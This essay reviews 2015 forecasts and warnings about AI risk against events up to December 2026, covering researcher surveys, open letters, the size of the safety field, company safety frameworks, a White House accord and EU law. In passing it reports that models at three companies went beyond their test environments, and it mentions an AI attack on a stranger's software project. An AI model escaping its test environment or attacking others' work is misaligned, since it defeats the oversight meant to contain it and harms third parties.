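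The calculation assumes that early research is useful, which Yudkowsky partly doubted because the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to test solutions on. It also assumes that something is coming, and Dyson would have said there had been no signal. Even so, the argument is strong enough to justify a modest research programme, which was the main request in 2015. Halting development would mean giving up far more, and justifying it would also require some reason to think the danger was close or the research badly behind.

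### What AI researchers expect

Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, loosely summarized expert opinion by saying that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century if trends continued. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has since led much larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. The first is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2023 survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

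Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
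| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the last two columns is a good reason not to rely on any single date. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers' forecast for jobs is almost seventy years later than their forecast for tasks. Another reason is that most of the people invited did not reply. The change between surveys is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. The forecast for tasks barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT.

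Tegmark's self-selected group in Puerto Rico now looks less eccentric than it might have, because many younger researchers could expect to live to the date forecast in the 2016 survey.

In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. The typical researcher therefore considers such a catastrophe unlikely, but it is not a fringe worry.

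### Which forecasts can be scored?

By late 2026 AI systems were doing original research. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had, with no human input, found the core of a new method for solving 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. The method refuted a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with its size. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) had cited the theory of computation as proof that many problems are "completely resistant to intelligence". Some certainly are, but 3-SAT is easier than computer scientists had assumed.

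Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Two sceptical forecasts have done badly. One contributor to Edge complained in 2015 that translation programs could not answer basic queries about what they had just translated, and thought researchers were "not getting appreciably closer" to machines that could process natural language. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely. In an essay excerpted in Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015), Neil Gershenfeld suggested that AI had reached the stage at which exponential growth usually meets its limits and extreme hopes and fears disappear. The growth has since continued, and the fears remain.

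Brooks's claims are harder to judge. He described the image software of 2015 accurately, but many of the gaps he listed have closed. A system that solves open research problems can also do more than a narrow trick. He can still point to the help that DeepMind's programmers give, and his "next few decades" have barely begun. Rees's estimate of "centuries" already looks too long for some human abilities, though not necessarily for all.

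The DeepMind founders were right that human-level AI was not around the corner in 2015. A generation from then lasts until about 2040, so the rest of their forecast is still open, as is Tegmark's, which refers to a "lifetime". Dyson's remark is hard to check because he never explained what would count as thinking. Bostrom's wide spread of dates would fit almost any outcome, and nobody can test his claim about a quick final step until machines reach human level. Omohundro cited McKinsey's prediction that AI and robotics would create more than $50 trillion of economic value by 2025. That deadline has passed, but the figure is also hard to check because there is no agreed way to separate the value these technologies created from everything else.

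### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

At least sixteen of the 2015 Edge contributors signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Ten of them had written or co-written warning essays: Russell, Yudkowsky, Tegmark, Harris, Omohundro, Tallinn, Rees and the three founders of DeepMind. The other six are Aguirre, Norvig, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Chris Anderson of TED and the writer Brian Christian. Bostrom and Dietterich are not among the signatories, which does not necessarily mean they disagreed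 with the statement.

Organisers verified the signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This checked the signatories' identities but not their expertise. The list puts a director of marketing science at Meta under "AI Scientists", and puts Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes under "Other Notable Figures".

A bigger difficulty is that the sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagree about all four can sign it. Schneier is the clearest example. In *When Thinking Machines Break the Law* (2015), he worried that legal systems based on punishing people would fail in unexpected ways with thinking machines. Two days after the extinction statement came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.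 He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

His reading was plausible. People usually fear pandemics and nuclear war because they could kill enormous numbers of people, not because they would kill everyone, so the comparison in the second half of the sentence softens the first half.

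Norvig's signature is also a little surprising. In 2015 he agreed that nobody knew how to build large, complex AI systems safely and reliably, but said the same of large, complex systems without AI. He pointed out that the framers of the US Constitution had specified the wrong goals on slavery, and that correcting the error took more than 600,000 lives. He named unemployment and inequality as his most serious concern about future AI, and thought that adding AI to a complex world "doesn't fundamentally change things". That view is hard to reconcile with making AI extinction risk a global priority, unless he had changed his mind or, like Schneier, read the sentence mildly.

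Dennett appeared to have moved further. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea of AI overtaking its creators and seizing control to an urban legend. He thought such alarms distracted people from a nearer danger, "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Eight years later he signed a warning himself, though he may have had the nearer danger in mind, since he had also written that society could destroy itself within days if the internet crashed.

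### The charge of distraction

Several prominent people did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted the absence of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* also named Gary Marcus, who did not sign even though he had just told the US Senate that AI needed more regulation.

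Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, critics whom Schneier quotes, suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, people should give more weight to urgent risks. AI was already causing concentrated harm, and it would worsen inequality and help power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies undermine freedom. Dennett had made much the same complaint in 2015. So had Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who wrote in another essay that Bensinger excerpts that people should worry first about machines making decisions they lack the intelligence to make.

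Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called for work on both immediate and later risks. In the press release he listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks. He argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for the later ones, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. The alien signal is also a reply, since a distant danger can still need early work. Neither reply settles how to divide limited money and political attention, but some work addresses both kinds of risk. For instance, Russell's household robots would need to learn human values long before any superintelligence did.

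Schneier was calm for a different reason. Following Brooks, he expected annoying and unpleasant machines to appear long before dangerous ones, so people would see trouble coming. The attack on a stranger's software project in July 2026 partly supports him, because it served as a warning and did little harm. Such warnings would be less reassuring if Bostrom is right that the last step will be quick, or if companies see them and carry on.

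### From a research agenda to a ban

The requests have grown much stronger since the mild open letter of January 2015, though not steadily. In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute published a letter warning of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) recounts that the letter called for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of systems. Russell, Tegmark and Tallinn signed it. Yudkowsky explained in *Time* that he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

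In October 2025 the institute went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed it, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, puts the number of signatories at more than 110,000. Zvi supported the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

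Broad agreement that AI could be disastrous has not led to agreement on what to do about it. The guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares who signed each letter. Leaders of most of the major AI companies, though not Meta, supported the extinction statement, which did not call for any specific action. Musk was the exception among company leaders in backing the 2023 pause, and none had signed the call for a prohibition by October 2025.

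Russell signed all three, and his language has also hardened. In 2015 he offered reasons for optimism and asked for research. Later, at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio urged developers to demonstrate that their systems were safe before training and deploying them. Russell added that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In May 2024 he backed a paper in *Science* that called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), he said that making AI more capable before understanding how to make it safe was "utterly reckless", and that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. He could still think the technical problem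 solvable, but companies were now building very capable systems without waiting for a solution.

By 2026 some of the pressure came from inside those companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is milder than asking for a ban, since even people who have not decided whether to slow down could find the tools useful. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists Hassabis among those who backed the call. In 2015 he and his co-founders had expected progress to be slow enough to give researchers time to deal with safety.

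## The record of action: research, money and law

Research was the most common request in the warning essays and the easiest to grant, because it needed money but no new law. Bostrom called the study of the control problem a "tiny but burgeoning" field and wanted to expand it immediately.

Within days of the San Juan meeting, Elon Musk, who had taken part, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January and said that most of it would pay for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. More than 300 groups applied, according to Carrier Management (2015). Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced 37 winning teams and a total of about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 a team. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended $1,186,000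 of that, and Musk's gift covered the rest.

Tegmark told an interviewer that all earlier investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent, and that this was the first in managing them wisely. He was exaggerating a little, because MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had existed for years. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the competition more cautiously, as an important step for a "nascent" field.

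One of the smaller grants went to AI Impacts, which later ran the large surveys of AI researchers. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that the group had won $49,310. Together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, this would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The grant, which came directly from the San Juan meeting, ran out long before the larger surveys but helped keep the group going.

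### About 600 people

Ten years later the field was bigger but still small. In September 2025 the equivalent of about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at organisations with a team for it. About 490 more worked on AI governance, policy and advocacy. Both figures are estimates, made by searching for organisations and using each one's website to estimate how many of its staff worked on the subject.

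The estimates are rough. They leave out many Chinese institutes, as well as university researchers who study the safety of language models but don't belong to a safety group. They list 10 people at Russell's centre at Berkeley, while one of its staff counted about 18. But they also include one organisation twice, and count staff at some policy institutes who mostly study other things. The true number of technical safety researchers is probably higher, but even double the estimate would be small compared with AI research as a whole. Grace's 2023 survey was answered by 2,778 researchers, who were only a minority of those she invited.

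The technical safety workforce has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, a rate that would make it nearly seven times as large in a decade. The yearly output of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which would make it 32 times as large over the same period. The comparison is imperfect because one figure counts people and the other counts papers, and researchers may publish more than they used to. Still, Bostrom's burgeoning field may well be a smaller part of AI research now than when he wrote.

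Total spending is harder to calculate because companies now pay for much of the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public, but that phrase doesn't give an amount to include in a total.

Most of the growth seems due more to the AI companies and their products than to the meeting. Of the 70 groups and individual researchers in the technical count, only five were active when the Edge essays came out, and 57 started in 2020 or later, as language models were becoming useful. Companies can also add people much faster than a grants programme can. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have switched from making models more capable to safety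 and security work, and that more than 100 others are following. The second group alone equals about a sixth of the 2025 count, though not all security work is alignment research.

The two sources of growth overlap, since DeepMind's founders helped organise the meeting. But many of today's researchers would probably have taken up the subject anyway once chatbots made it hard to ignore.

### Did the field need mathematicians?

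Bostrom guessed that the talents most needed "at this stage" were mathematics, theoretical computer science and maybe philosophy. For the first few years this looked right. Russell's group at Berkeley, for example, proved theorems about idealised agents to study off switches and the learning of human values.

The field then moved away from theory. In the 2025 count, only about a dozen people were in groups focused mainly on mathematical or philosophical foundations. About 120 worked in groups devoted to interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, and about 100 in groups that mainly test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Even MIRI, long the home of the theoretical approach, had turned from technical research to advocacy.

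These are counts of research topics, not of researchers' degrees, and many people with mathematics degrees study language models. The counts also don't refute Bostrom, because he was describing what the field needed, and organisations may have hired engineers because models to experiment on had suddenly become available. But he did not mention the experimental skills that most of the work now requires. Philosophy has been more useful than his "maybe" suggested, since writing a constitution for a model, or good advice on ethical dilemmas to train it with, is closer to moral philosophy than to engineering.

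### Guidelines from the companies and the White House

The requests that needed governments have fared less well. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| 2015 request | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (Rees) | Company safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary, though California requires large developers to publish one |
| | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
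| Legal framework (Omohundro) | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Binding |
| | EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Enacted but postponed |
| | EU strict product liability | Binding from 9 December 2026 |
| Treaties (Tallinn) | Declarations from AI summits | Voluntary |
| | A treaty limiting advanced AI | None |
| A say for people outside the company (implied by Harris) | Early US government access to new models | Voluntary on paper |
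| | US export-control order against Anthropic | Binding, but short-lived |
| | FRONTIER Act and Amodei's five principles | Proposed |

Rees asked for guidelines to promote "responsible innovation", and the industry now has many. In 2023 fifteen leading American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Biden built an executive order on those commitments, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

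The leading developers have also published safety frameworks, in which a company lists dangerous abilities and the precautions it will take if a model acquires them. These frameworks are weak because the company sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and decides what to do next. Anthropic, for instance, announced in autumn 2026 that it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but lets them decide most of the framework's content.

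The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds outside checks. "Super intelligence" here is just the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of protection:

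1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work;
3. an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems, after three of the six disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

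Two months later the companies agreed to target dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards should be in place, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

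This goes well beyond what Rees asked for, and an auditor could find problems that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. But no law obliges the companies to keep these commitments. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

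### European law and the missing treaty

Omohundro wanted a legal and economic framework that rewards good behaviour. The closest thing to it is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their sale. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

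The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. This delay matters more for Dennett's worry about clueless machines with too much authority than for the dangers in the warning essays. For those dangers, the bigger gap is the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The first mistake Yudkowsky feared could happen during that stage, and so could incidents like the ones the American companies disclosed.

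Europe is also adopting strict product liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Strict liability comes closest to the economic incentive Omohundro had in mind, but it rewards careful companies, whereas he hoped to extend such incentives to AI systems themselves.

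Tallinn has had the least success. Governments have responded to AI mostly with declarations rather than the treaties and protocols he had in mind. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on how powerful AI systems may become.

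The later summits moved away from AI safety. In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris in 2025 to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Kratsios went further and argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

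There are small signs of movement the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself limit AI, but the two governments would need some such channel before they could agree on limits. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe Team Human, a new public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

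### Whose finger is on the switch?

Harris's picture of ten young men wondering whether to flip a switch raises the question of who else should have a say. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he had concerns about a similar policy, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

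Ten days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

The episode shows that a government can take a finished model off the market almost overnight, but that answers only part of Harris's question. An export order controls who may use a model, while the young men he described were deciding whether to run one at all, and a company can do that in private.

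Critics have also objected to how the government uses its influence. Officials kept the voluntary framework secret, and critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) called it a licensing regime. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to do so, the FRONTIER Act. A secret arrangement between officials and a few companies does little to involve more people in the decisions.

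Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 go further than the order. He wants a federal law that provides for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or began using it internally, so the rules would apply before release. The government could block dangerous training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Dietterich wanted people to control a similar step.

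Anthropic has begun a weaker version on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, two weeks is a short time to find out whether a new model is trustworthy, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

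### Capture, liability and China

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the day of Amodei's essay. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out rivals. People outside the right are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some researchers quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* doubt the danger itself, and one accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train".

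The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can, so a law that imposed these on every developer would protect the large companies. But the speed limit applies to whoever has just trained a much stronger model, and gives developers that are behind time to catch up. A company that wanted to lock in its lead would be unlikely to ask for that, although it might well ask for a law that made its closest rivals wait too.

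Sacks argues that safety is the developers' job and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Liability has advantages, because no regulator has to guess in advance which models are dangerous, and companies pay for the harm they do. It works well for crashes, bad medical advice and most hacking. It is much weaker against the catastrophes in the warning essays, since nobody would survive an extinction to sue, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

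The worry about China is harder to answer. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that America was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. If that is right, any delay that binds only American companies helps China. Amodei shares this worry and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down while keeping export controls on China and seeking its cooperation on safety. Whether America can wait 60 to 90 days without losing its lead depends on how large that lead is, and the wait would recur with each big advance. The argument is stronger against a long halt by one country than against a short wait or an agreement that covers both countries.

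For now, most of this is talk. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside his company. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
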